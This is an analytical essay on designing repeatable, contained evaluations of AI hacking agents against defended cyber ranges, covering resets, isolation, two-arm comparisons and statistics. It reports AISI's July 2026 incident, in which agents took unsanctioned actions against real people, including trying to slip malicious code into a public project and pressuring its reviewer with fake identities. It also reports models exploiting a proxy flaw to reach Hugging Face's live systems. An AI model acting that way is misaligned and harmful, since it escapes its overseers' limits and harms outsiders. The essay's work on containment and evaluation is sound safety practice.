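Cooperation with vendors can affect what the public learns, as product testing shows. AV-Comparatives' *LSASS Credential Dumping Certification 2026 CrowdStrike Falcon Enterprise* (2026) certifies that Falcon met the testing organisation's criteria for stopping one kind of credential theft. AV-Comparatives publishes these reports only for vendors that pass, and gives the others private feedback. This may well improve products, but readers can't tell how many failed. An AI evaluator with several partners should announce the products before testing and report on all of them.

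Evaluators can also rent a complete range from SpecterOps, a security company that sells attack testing and training. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* page advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones and the option to run many copies at once, but lists no prices. SpecterOps calls the service neutral and says that AI developers and government evaluators trust it. The page quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks, which is good evidence of the company's experience but not of its neutrality.

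SpecterOps also claims in a 2026 datasheet that current models struggle with long attack chains. The claim looks out of date now that models have completed The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and SpecterOps has an interest in making it because it sells large ranges.

Cloud Range, another vendor, launched a range for testing AI agents in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* repeats the company's claim that its simulated networks include licensed tools. If so, customers may not need to buy each tool themselves. But a licence that lets Cloud Range run a tool may not let customers publish how it performed, so they should ask to see the clause on publishing results. The range also seems to be aimed mainly at companies that want to use AI agents in their security teams, so it may need changes before it can measure attacks.

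An evaluator who rents a range depends less on the makers of individual defences and more on the range's owner, who controls the settings and may keep the details secret. Evaluators should insist on a full defence profile and the right to check it from the agent's machine. They should also ask which AI companies have used the same scenario, because a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the network if the developer has already practised on it.

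## Making runs repeatable and keeping them contained

Evaluators will want to use a defended range many times, and other people will want to check their results. A rerun repeats the test on the same range. A rebuild sets up the same range at another laboratory. A replication tests the same claim on a different range, such as whether an agent that got past one company's login also gets past another's.

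Evaluators cannot exactly rebuild a test environment that uses a hosted defence, meaning one that runs on its vendor's servers, because nobody outside the vendor can return the service to an earlier state. Reruns are also unreliable because the vendor can change the service between runs. Replication is still possible, but if the result differs, evaluators may not be able to tell whether the agent, the network or the defence caused the difference.

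In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem from tests of defending agents. They recorded one simulated attack in three log formats and gave the logs to two simple programs. Both detected all five stages of the attack in every format, but in the format that split related facts across separate records, one program could identify the responsible process for only three stages. Testing that program on a single format would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others. The experiment used only 11 events and didn't test attackers.

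An AI agent can behave differently from one run to the next, even after a perfect reset. In AgentCyberRange, an open benchmark from Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web vulnerabilities across three attempts with the same prompt and targets, but it found only 17 of those in more than one attempt. Repeatability therefore means starting each run under the same conditions, and evaluators still need several runs to see how much the outcome varies.

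### What changes between runs

Some changes happen at the vendor, while others are left over from the previous run or come from the reset itself.

| What changes | Effect on the next run | Does restoring a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed firewall rules | The WAF may block an attack that got through last week | No, the vendor controls them |
| Risk models | The same login may get a different score | No, the vendor controls them |
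| Reputation data | The agent's network address may look worse after each attack | No, the vendor holds it |
| Lockout counters | An account may start the run locked, or close to it | Only if the range stores the counters |
| Cached sessions | The agent may find an account that is still logged in | Only if the range stores the sessions and nobody was logged in when the builders took the snapshot |
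| Certificates | They expire, so logins may fail for everyone | No, the old expiry date comes back with them |
| Clocks | One-time codes and Kerberos tickets stop working | No, restoring often causes the fault |

With hosted defences, the order of runs can affect the results. If evaluators finish all of one model's runs before starting the next model's, the second model may face a service that has already received ten similar attacks from the same address. Alternating between models spreads this effect more evenly but doesn't remove it.

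If the builders restore a January snapshot in June, any 90-day certificates in it will have expired. Setting the clocks back to January would make the certificates valid again, but connections to any outside service would probably fail because the dates would no longer agree. It is better to keep the clocks correct and have the range issue new certificates at each reset.

The agent can change too. Most models run on the AI company's servers, so evaluators should record the most specific model name the company offers, along with the version of the agent software. Liu and colleagues recorded both, but their prompts also allowed agents to install extra tools from public package servers, which may supply newer versions later. A local copy of the packages, frozen on one date, would prevent this.

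### A reset in nine steps

The order of the steps matters, because some of them would destroy or spoil what others need.

1. Stop the agent, cut its network connection and revoke its access keys.
2. Copy the logs and the agent's transcript to a machine outside the range, since the next steps will erase them.
3. Delete the agent's machine and create a new one from a clean image.
4. Restore all the range's machines from snapshots that the builders took at the same time, with nobody logged in.
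5. Synchronise the clocks and renew any certificate that could expire during the run.
6. Clear everything the snapshots don't cover. At a hosted identity provider, this means ending all sessions, resetting changed passwords, and deleting any accounts, devices or second factors the agent added.
7. Compare the running configuration with the defence profile.
8. Have the scripted employees log in, and run the checks on the WAF and bot defence.
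9. Clear any failed logins and rate limits that the checks caused, then start the agent and record the time.

Step 3 is worth doing even if the agent's machine looks clean, because notes or stolen passwords left there could help the next agent, as leftover progress did in RAND's tests.

Step 4 covers all the machines at once because each Windows computer shares a secret with its domain controller and, by default, changes it every 30 days. If the builders restore a laptop from an older snapshot than the controller's, the secrets may not match, in which case the laptop can't log in to the domain. A range that runs for months may need new snapshots for the same reason.

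Software can do most of this work. The toolchain for AgentCyberRange creates a new container for each attempt, waits until the targets are ready and cleans up afterwards. It also records why each run ended, such as when time ran out or the agent couldn't log in to the AI company's service. Liu and colleagues can therefore separate an agent's failures from faults in the test setup.

Builders should test the reset before they rely on it. They can create a file on every machine, lock an account, register a new phone and leave a session open, then reset the range and check that all four changes are gone.

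### Records for a service that nobody can freeze

Evaluators can't reset a vendor's rules or risk models, but they can record enough to detect many changes. They should export the service's configuration before and after each batch of runs to check whether anyone on their side changed a setting, though the export usually won't reveal changes to the vendor's own rules. Recording each run's exact start and end times in a single time zone lets evaluators compare their results with the vendor's announcements or ask the vendor about a particular day.

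Evaluators can best detect changes in the service by sending a fixed set of probe requests before and after each batch of runs. The set should include attacks the service ought to block, ordinary requests it ought to allow, and borderline cases, which are the most likely to reveal a small change. For an identity provider, it should also include logins from a known and an unknown device. Evaluators should record the full response to each probe, including any score, because a score can change substantially before the decision does.

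A larger set of probes can detect smaller changes. If an update changes the response to 5% of requests, 20 randomly chosen probes would all miss it 36% of the time, while 60 would all miss it about 5% of the time. Even 60 probes could still miss a new rule against one rare attack.

Short batches make it easier to tell when a service changed. In the engineering firm's budget, two copies of the range complete 60 runs in 30 days, so a batch of six runs takes three days. If the probes give different results before and after a batch, the service changed within those three days. The evaluators can then repeat the six runs or report them separately. They should decide in advance how large a difference in probe results counts as a change, so that they can't discard a batch just because they dislike its result.

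Probes can also cause the drift they are meant to detect, because a vendor may lower the reputation of an address that keeps sending attacks. Evaluators should send most probes from a separate address and only a few from the agent's own.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

A range that uses a hosted defence needs an internet connection, and an agent may use that connection for something else. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which this happened. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models on two ranges. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for cyberattacks.

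In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

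AISI had left the connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out of the test environment. The activity began on 25 July but went unnoticed until 28 July, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI mentions several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompts probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent it.

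The incident also affected repeatability, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files online that later agents found and used. Resetting the range could not have removed this material, so the later runs were not independent of the earlier ones. An evaluator who counted all the runs as independent attempts could overstate how reliably the model succeeds on its own.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, with support from the NCSC, AISI had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most evaluation work:

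- It tightened its controls on internet access, and staff must now justify that access instead of granting it by default.
- It introduced monitoring during runs that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations, with extra checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

These changes seem well matched to the causes, though the public account of them comes from AISI itself. In August, AISI said it was arranging an independent review of the incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

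### Isolation, emulators and allow-lists

Evaluators can cut the range off completely, replace the outside service with a local emulator, or allow connections only to a short list of approved destinations.

| Option | What it keeps | What it loses | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Exact resets of everything that runs locally | Cloud identity, commercial bot defence, and tools or vulnerability reports from the internet | The agent attacks the software that runs the virtual machines |
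| Local emulator | Exact resets, plus the format of cloud tokens and requests | The vendor's risk scoring and detection | The agent succeeds through a fault that exists only in the emulator |
| Narrow allow-list | The vendor's real service | Exact resets, and any site an attacker could use that isn't on the list | The agent misuses an approved service or attacks the gateway |

Fully isolated tests are the safest and the easiest to repeat, but isolation limits the claims they can support. Zero Energy, for example, had no cloud identity provider and, according to Help Net Security, none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that most real companies have.

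A cloud identity provider may use the same web address for all its customers, so an allow-list that permits the address also lets the agent reach strangers' login pages. The evaluators need a gateway that reads each request and passes on only those meant for their own tenant. They should also stop the identity provider from sending emails or text messages to real people. These limits have to apply to every machine in the range, since the agent may take over a machine that has more access than its own.

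The gateway can itself become a target. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes an OpenAI evaluation in which models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that supplied software packages. They reached the internet and then the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A gateway therefore needs its own monitoring and should block all traffic if it fails. If the evaluators only need software packages, copying them into the range before the run is safer than using a gateway.

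Diario TI also reports a proposal by Ava Callegari, a writer at WebProNews, to move through these options in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks, then allow approved destinations with decoy data, and use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with human approval for some actions. For most teams, a good approach would be to do the main runs in full isolation and add a small, closely watched batch with the hosted service. The small batch would show whether the local substitute gives misleading results, and its short length would make it easier for a person to watch throughout.

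### An open range and a live network

AgentCyberRange and the ARTEMIS test are at opposite ends of the trade-off between repeatability and realism. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating AI agents, on a working university network alongside ten human professionals.

| | AgentCyberRange | ARTEMIS test |
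|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 web applications, plus 8 networks with 156 internal hosts | About 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets |
| Starting position | Outside, with only the target's address in the hardest setting | Student-level account and VPN access |
| Defences | Separate subnets, with antivirus, honeypots or a simulated defender in some networks | Kerberos login, firewalls on hosts, strict patching; intrusion detection and endpoint protection on higher-risk systems |
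| Important gap | No Windows domain attacks or abuse of cloud identity | IT staff let flagged actions through |
| Can others rebuild it? | Yes, from published files | No |

The descriptions of both targets mention no WAF, MFA or bot defence, so neither test is good evidence about those controls.

AgentCyberRange is easy to copy because all of its targets run in containers, and Liu and colleagues used a single Linux server with 32 processor cores. The agents sometimes regained access after antivirus software removed their files, but they left warnings in the logs and repeatedly set off the range's honeypots, which are decoy services that raise an alarm when someone touches them. A security team that read those warnings might have stopped the agents.

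The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were valid. The models it used date from 2025 and are far less capable than current ones, so the ranking is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

The network's defences were real, but the IT team knew about the test and approved flagged actions that it would otherwise have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "authentic defensive conditions were absent". Jones (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, nevertheless calls the network "hardened" in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, written for Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services. That seems too strong, since both ARTEMIS and most of the professionals found servers that still had their default administrator passwords.

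The live network contained things that range builders rarely think to include, such as an old server with an outdated login page. The human participants gave up on the server because their browsers refused to open the page, but ARTEMIS got in.

Nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions, because the university fixed the reported flaws before publication and a working network keeps changing. Lin and colleagues published the code for ARTEMIS, so others can try the same agent on a different network. They also suggest building replicas of the environment that others could run, which would restore some repeatability but would not have real users.

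The researchers' approach to containment is worth copying even in an isolated range. A researcher watched each agent session live, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, so they had a fallback if one control failed. They saw no agent go outside the agreed scope.

### Publishing a range or keeping it unseen

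Publishing a range lets other people check the result, find faults and test new models under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues published their targets and toolchain. Their benchmark includes 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which they reported to the software's developers before adding them.

The drawback is that future models may learn the range from their training data. A model that has seen the solution may complete the range quickly without being any better at hacking. If agents have internet access, they could also look up the solution during the run.

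*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) abandoned a home-built range in favour of retired practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box, partly because other researchers would have needed the equipment to host the range themselves. It suggested reserving some of the machines as an unseen test set, which would stop developers from tuning an agent on them. However, many retired machines have public solutions, so the model may already know the solutions to the reserved ones.

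Even a private range is partly exposed each time an evaluator tests a model on the AI company's servers, because the transcript passes through those servers and may contain most of the solution. Evaluators should get a written promise that the company won't train on the transcripts. They should also put a unique, meaningless string in the range's files. If a later model can complete the string from its first half, its training data probably included those files.

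Licences may prevent evaluators from sharing complete machine images, but they can usually publish the following even if the range stays private:

- the defence profile and the starting position
- the reset procedure and the results of the probes, without the probes themselves
- the model name, agent software, token limit and outcome of every run
- a cryptographic fingerprint of the range's files, which lets an auditor confirm later that nobody altered them

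Evaluators who publish a range can also publish its build scripts and the checks that decide whether a run succeeded. They should generate new passwords and keys for each copy so that an agent can't reuse the published ones. But they should withhold working attacks on software that real companies still use.

The best compromise is probably to build two versions with the same defences but different vulnerabilities and routes, then publish one and keep the other private. If a new model does much better on the public version, it may have seen that version in training. The two versions may also differ in difficulty, so evaluators should first test both with a model that finished training before publication. Once models routinely solve the private version, evaluators can publish it too and build a replacement.

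## Testing with the defences on and off

Once a range resets reliably, evaluators can measure how much its defences reduce an agent's success. They test the same agent in two sets of runs, or arms, that are meant to differ only in whether the specified defences are on (the defended arm) or off (the undefended arm). If the agent succeeds less often in the defended arm and nothing else differed, the defences are probably the reason.

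### Keeping everything else the same

Both arms need the same model version, agent software, tools, token and time limits, and starting position. The prompt must also match, because an agent that expects a WAF may work differently from the start. The simplest solution is one prompt that doesn't mention the defences.

The same limits can still affect the arms differently. Some defences mainly slow an agent down, so a 24-hour limit may cut off none of the undefended runs but most of the defended ones. The delay is a real effect of the defences, but evaluators should report the runs that were cut off as failures within 24 hours, because the agent might have succeeded in 48.

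Evaluators also have to define "off" for each defence. A WAF can run in log-only mode, which still records what it would have blocked. For MFA, "off" means that a correct password is enough, since the applications still need a login. Endpoint protection and monitoring tools are best removed completely, because attackers can sometimes use them. In *Synthetic APTs*, AI attackers took over the defenders' own endpoint management tool in 8 of 10 runs on an enterprise network. A defence can therefore make an attack easier, and a two-arm test will show this only if the tool is absent from the undefended arm.

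Evaluators can easily leave a defence on by accident or by default. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested AI agents that configure Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial endpoint protection product. The tests attacked an eight-machine Windows network with NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing tool. In the baseline runs, the blocking rules that the agents could choose were off, but the product's automatic response stayed on at its default setting. In later runs, that automatic response accounted for 29% to 100% of all blocks. The baseline worked for measuring the effect of the rules, but it would be a poor estimate of how NodeZero performs against an unprotected network.

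### Checking that each defence works

Before each run, evaluators should check that every defence lets a legitimate user through, refuses something it ought to refuse, and logs both. For the engineering firm, the checks could look like this:

| Defence | Legitimate action that should work | Bad action that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| WAF | A customer uploads a drawing | A tester sends the standard harmless test attack |
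| Bot defence | An employee opens the login page in a browser | A script sends more requests than the limit allows |
| MFA | An employee logs in with a password and passkey | A tester enters the same password without the passkey |
| Session limits | An employee opens a second page without logging in again | A tester uses a session token that an administrator has revoked |
| Internal firewall | An approved machine opens the file server | An ordinary laptop tries to open the file server |
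| Endpoint protection | An office program starts | A tester copies a harmless antivirus test file onto the machine |

The legitimate action is included to detect a defence that refuses everyone, and the logs show whether the refusal came from the defence under test or from something else.

The bad action should succeed in the undefended arm. If a correct password still doesn't open an account when MFA is supposedly off, the arms are more alike than the evaluators think, and the comparison will understate the effect of MFA.

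Evaluators should repeat the checks after each run. If a defence has stopped working, the logs should show whether the agent disabled it or it failed by itself. Disabling a defence counts as a legitimate attack, but if it failed by itself, evaluators should repeat the run.

Prinos and Brush automated part of this. Before each experiment, their software ran seven checks, including whether every machine was reachable and its endpoint protection healthy, and refused to start if it found a serious problem. This saved time, since a single run could take up to four hours. But none of the checks sent a test attack, so they would catch a missing defence more easily than one that was running but not blocking anything.

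### Running the arms in mixed order

If all the undefended runs are finished before the defences are switched on, other things may change in the meantime, though this order requires only one configuration change.

Prinos and Brush give an example from two baseline runs with the same settings on the same network. The automatic response logged 111 blocks on 18 May and 991 two days later, almost nine times as many. If the undefended runs had all taken place on the first day and the defended runs on the second, the evaluators would have attributed the change to their defences, when it had happened inside the product.

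Mixing the order spreads such changes over both arms. Evaluators can group the runs in pairs, one defended and one undefended, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. If they have two copies of the range, each should host both arms equally often. They should write down the order and the number of runs before they start, so that nobody can stop early because the results look good.

Mixing the order of runs doesn't help if one run affects the next. In early trials by Prinos and Brush, old alerts raised the machines' risk scores, and the security product then isolated machines and restricted accounts so quickly that several tests in a row produced almost no results. They later cleared the alerts between runs, a step that belongs in the reset procedure.

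### How each success happened

A success in the defended arm does not necessarily mean that the agent beat a defence. Suppose an agent copies the engineering firm's designs while MFA is on. The logs may show that it:

- went through MFA, by presenting a second factor that the identity provider accepted
- went round MFA, for instance by using a mail server that accepts a password alone
- never met MFA, because it exploited a flaw in the customer portal that needs no login

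All three are successful attacks, but only the first is evidence that the agent can defeat MFA. The second shows a gap in how the firm deployed MFA, and the third would probably have happened with MFA off too. For each defence, evaluators should therefore report how many successes fell into each group.

Some attacks succeed because of faults in the test. During development, the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran an attacking and a defending agent on one shared machine. The attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to bypass the defender's protections. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine.

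In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to automate most of the laborious work of reading logs. They analysed 1,435 attempts at CTF puzzles by six models. Two AI judges from different companies labelled each step, found the first real exploit and compared its position with the point where the flag first appeared. Depending on the benchmark, the logs showed a working exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with 93.5% of those labelled genuine solves and 86.7% of those labelled successes without a demonstrated exploit.

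Not all of the remaining flags were obtained by cheating. Humans reviewed 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning and decided that the model had worked out 115 of them. Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method that looked only at the command that produced the flag, but it barely distinguished supported successes from unsupported ones. The same command can result from analysis in one run and be a lucky find in another, so the judge must also be given the steps that came before it.

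For a defended range, the judges would need both the agent's transcript and the defences' logs, and neither is complete. Prinos and Brush found 15 cases in which NodeZero recorded that something had stopped its attack, but the defensive product's log showed no matching block for two of them. Microsoft also reports some events only once an hour for each process, which makes it hard to match an alert to a particular action.

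### Adding or removing one defence at a time

Comparing results with all the defences on and all of them off doesn't show which defence made the difference. Testing every combination would, but the number of combinations doubles with each added defence. Microsoft's endpoint protection has more than 100 basic settings, according to Prinos and Brush. If each could only be on or off, 100 settings would give 2^100 combinations, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

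The ten defences in the engineering firm's profile can be combined in 1,024 ways. Testing every combination with ten day-long runs would keep two copies of the range busy for 14 years. Evaluators can instead test each defence on its own, or turn off one defence at a time while leaving the other nine on. Either approach needs 12 configurations, including one with no defences and one with all ten. At ten runs each, that is 120 runs, or 60 days on two copies.

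The two methods can give opposite answers, as these invented results from ten runs of each configuration show:

| Defences | Successes with neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account lockout and a limit per address | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MFA on staff logins and a WAF on the portal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Lockout and the address limit both stop password guessing. Adding either one alone cuts the agent's successes from 9 to 3, but removing either from the full set changes nothing because the other still stops the guessing. MFA and the WAF protect different entrances. Adding only one of them seems useless because the agent gets in through the other entrance, but removing either from the full set raises the agent's successes from 3 to 9.

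Evaluators can add defences to find out what an unprotected company should buy first, or remove them to find out what a well-protected company would lose without one of them. For most AI evaluations, it seems best to compare the full set with none, and then remove from the full set the one or two defences that matter most to the claim being tested.

The firm's builders could also group the defences into the perimeter, the login and the internal protections, and switch each group on or off as a whole. This gives only eight combinations, and ten runs of each would take 40 days on two copies. The results would show whether the groups overlap or depend on each other, but not which defence within a group was responsible for that group's effect.

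### A rate limit that looked like a filter

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how easily evaluators can credit the wrong defence. The experiment used four small chat services that imitated applications built on a language model. One had no defences, one had a filter that refused known attack phrases, and one had usage limits, including five requests per second. The last had the filter, the limits and some further controls.

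Maiorano then sent each service scripted attack requests. The requests first arrived so quickly that the rate limit refused them regardless of content, so the service with only usage limits and the fully defended service both blocked 98% to 100% of them. When Maiorano slowed the requests to stay below the limit, the service with only usage limits blocked none of the 60 original requests. The fully defended service blocked 6 (10%), as many as the filter blocked alone.

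The service blocked nearly everything with all its defences on, and its block rate was similar with only usage limits and no filter. Testing only the fully defended service could have led evaluators to wrongly credit the filter for this.

The same thing could happen in a network range. If an agent starts with a fast scan and exceeds the rate limit per address, the limit alone may block its later requests, and an evaluator who sees only the refusals may credit the WAF. Evaluators should count each defence's refusals separately, which is easy because a rate limit normally returns error 429 and a WAF normally returns error 403. A run with the rate limit off would then show what the WAF does alone.

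Maiorano also had a language model reword the attacks, and the filter's block rate fell from 10% to 2%. A defence's score against a fixed list of attacks can therefore be too high, since an agent can change its approach after a refusal. The study used scripted requests and very simple services, so its percentages are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against agents on company networks, but the confusion between the two defences doesn't depend on those details.

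### Testing the stages apart

Assumed breach lets evaluators test the inside of a network even when the perimeter stops most runs. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea and gave agents the correct answer to the first stage whenever they failed it.

The researchers tested five open-source hacking agents on 50 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Each agent first had to identify the vulnerability. If it couldn't, they told it what the vulnerability was and let it try the exploit. They rebuilt each target before every run so that nothing remained from earlier attempts.

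| Help available | Identified the vulnerability | Exploited it, with the correct answer supplied if needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% to 58% | 48% to 66% |
| A library of tested exploit templates | 84% to 90% | 62% to 90% |

In 51 cases without the library, an agent failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it once it knew the answer. An ordinary test would have recorded all of these as failures, which suggests that such tests can seriously underestimate exploitation skill.

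Yu and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 90% success at exploitation and about 50% at reconnaissance. This exaggerates the gap, because the 90% comes from an agent that had the template library and the 50% from agents that didn't. Without the library, the best agent identified 54% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 66%, a gap of 12 percentage points.

The targets had no active defences, but the method would work in a defended range. The engineering firm's evaluators could start the agent on the internet in some runs and on one employee's machine in others, and report the two sets of results separately. The runs that start on the employee's machine may be somewhat too easy, because an agent that had to break in first might already have used much of its token budget.

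### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 undefended runs and 4 of 10 defended ones. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the defences made no difference.

The 13 successes could be distributed among the 20 runs in 77,520 ways, all equally likely if the defences have no effect. The undefended arm has 9 successes in 2,100 of these and all 10 in another 120, so the chance of at least 9 is 2,220 ÷ 77,520, or about 2.9%. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.057.

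The p-value from Fisher's test narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the success rates differ by 50 percentage points. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. Newcombe's method, also common, gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 8 to 75 points, which excludes zero. Evaluators should choose their method in advance and always publish the raw counts. The defences probably helped here, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

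Ten runs per arm are often too few. If the true success rates were 90% and 40%, Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 47% of the time, compared with about 91% for 20 runs per arm. Doubling the number of runs would add about $21,000 to the engineering firm's budget, but seems well worth the money.

If the agent fails in all ten defended runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% upper bound. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time has a 0.74^10, or about 5%, chance of failing ten times in a row. Twenty straight failures reduce the upper bound to 14%, and 59 reduce it to 5%.

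These calculations assume independent runs. Thirty flags in one run are not independent results, because one stolen password may unlock many of them. Similarly, Maiorano calculated p-values as if 300 reworded requests were independent, although they came from 60 originals, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

### Time, cost and alerts

Success rates don't always show a defence's effect. In one experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker won control of the network's central account system both with and without a defender. But the best undefended session took 4 hours and 11 minutes, while the defended one took 12 hours and 9 minutes. A company could use that extra time to notice the attack and respond.

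Average finishing times can mislead, because they leave out failed runs. If the four successful defended runs took five hours on average and the nine undefended ones took seven, the defences probably stopped all the slower runs rather than speeding the agent up. It is better to report how many of the ten runs in each arm had succeeded after 6, 12 and 24 hours.

The easiest way to compare costs is to divide the total spent on all runs by the number of successes. At $200 per run, ten runs cost about $222 per success if nine succeed and $500 per success if four do.

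Alerts show how visible an attack was, but they are a poor measure of whether it succeeded. In *Synthetic APTs*, the fastest detection came after about 8 minutes, and the attacker still compromised all 12 machines. In another run, the attacker took over the whole network in 84 minutes without the defender noticing. Activity unrelated to the attack can also trigger alerts. One rule that Prinos and Brush tested, meant to stop credential theft, fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity rather than on the attacker's tools.

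MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques in its ATT&CK database, scores detection and protection separately when it evaluates endpoint security products. In the detection tests, blocking is off, so the simulated attack can continue to the end and the product has a chance to raise an alert at each step. In the protection tests, blocking is on, and MITRE looks at whether and how early the product stops the attack. If MITRE combined the two, it couldn't tell whether a product that blocked the first step would have detected the later ones.

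AI evaluators could copy this by adding a third arm in which the defences log but don't block. This arm would show how many of the agent's steps each defence can detect. Prinos and Brush point out that MITRE's published results don't disclose which settings vendors change to improve their scores. Evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing a defence profile for every arm.

### AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*

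No published test seems to run the same AI agent against the same network both with and without MFA, a WAF or bot defence. All seven login pages in *Broken Gates* had a bot defence, and Zero Energy had no undefended arm. The closest published comparison concerns active defenders.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, compares the same networks with and without AI defenders, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Defenders could change firewall rules and passwords, stop programs and isolate machines. On the two commercial ranges, they also had full network plans, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start.

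The paper reports that attackers captured 41% to 100% of the available flags or machines in undefended ranges, and 0% to 55% against AI defenders. The detailed results are more mixed:

| Network | Undefended | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-source range, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Large open-source range, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
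| Commercial enterprise range | 6 machines in one session, 11 in another | 6 machines against Opus 4.6, 11 against alias2-mini |
| Commercial military range | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | 0 machines against either model, in 5 to 7 hours |

The upper figure of 55% appears to come from the enterprise range, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. That figure leaves out several weaker results. When only one machine in the large open-source range was defended, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, about as many as with no defender. The alias2-mini defender did not change the number of machines lost on the enterprise range, partly because it locked itself out after four hours.

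In the large open-source range, the defenders protected all the flags by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable. This would also have locked out employees and customers, so these defenders would fail the check with a legitimate user. One central defender did this for $1.31 in model fees, but that isn't evidence that a usable defence is cheap.

The comparison on the military range isn't fair, because the undefended attacker had about seven times as long. In its first undefended session, the attacker gained 3 machines in just over four hours, which is a better baseline for a defended session of similar length. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The paper attributes that result mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections.

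There were also very few sessions. The attacker took 6 machines in one undefended session on the enterprise range, the same number it took against Opus 4.6, although some machines had crashed in the undefended one. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference between 11 and 6 came from the defender. The paper acknowledges that defenders behave differently each time and that evaluators need multiple runs.

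The researchers also have a commercial interest. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, and others for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two commercial ranges. Both companies benefit if customers conclude that ranges need AI defenders. To their credit, the researchers published alias2-mini's failures in detail.

The experiments are good evidence that an active defender can stop or delay an AI attacker, at least one as noisy as Opus 4.6 was here. But each defender changed many things at once, so the results don't show what any single control contributed. The experiments also tested active defenders rather than the login and perimeter defences that most ranges have lacked.

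### Twenty runs without an undefended arm

Many of the same researchers followed up with *Synthetic APTs* in June 2026. It reused the two commercial ranges, with AI defenders in all 20 runs. Opus 4.6 attacked in each run, imitating one of five known hacking groups. The researchers tested each imitated group once against each defender model on each range.

All ten attacks on the enterprise range succeeded, each compromising 2 to 12 machines. None of the ten attacks on the military range succeeded, although in one the attacker compromised two machines after the defender's session had ended. If both ranges were equally difficult, a difference this large would almost never happen by chance (p is about 0.00001).

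The cause of the split is less clear. The paper calls the network's layout the "sole determinant" of the outcome, because the military range was divided into well-separated parts. But the ranges also differed in their passwords, software and number of organisations. To show that separation was decisive, researchers would need to compare two versions of one range that differ only in how strictly they separate the machines.

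The study also cannot show how much the defenders helped, because it had no runs without them. It cites the earlier paper for undefended results, but misquotes it as finding that defenders reduced attackers' success *by* 0% to 55%. The earlier paper found that defenders reduced it *to* between 0% and 55%, which is a much larger effect.

On the study's enterprise range, attackers compromised an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Alias2-mini lost more machines to each of the five imitated groups, but five pairs are too few to rule out chance (a two-sided sign test gives p of about 0.06). The researchers attribute most of the difference to alias2-mini's failure to change the preset passwords on its own security tools. Evaluators could easily test that explanation by changing those passwords before half of the runs and leaving everything else the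 same.

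## Stating what a result shows when defences were missing

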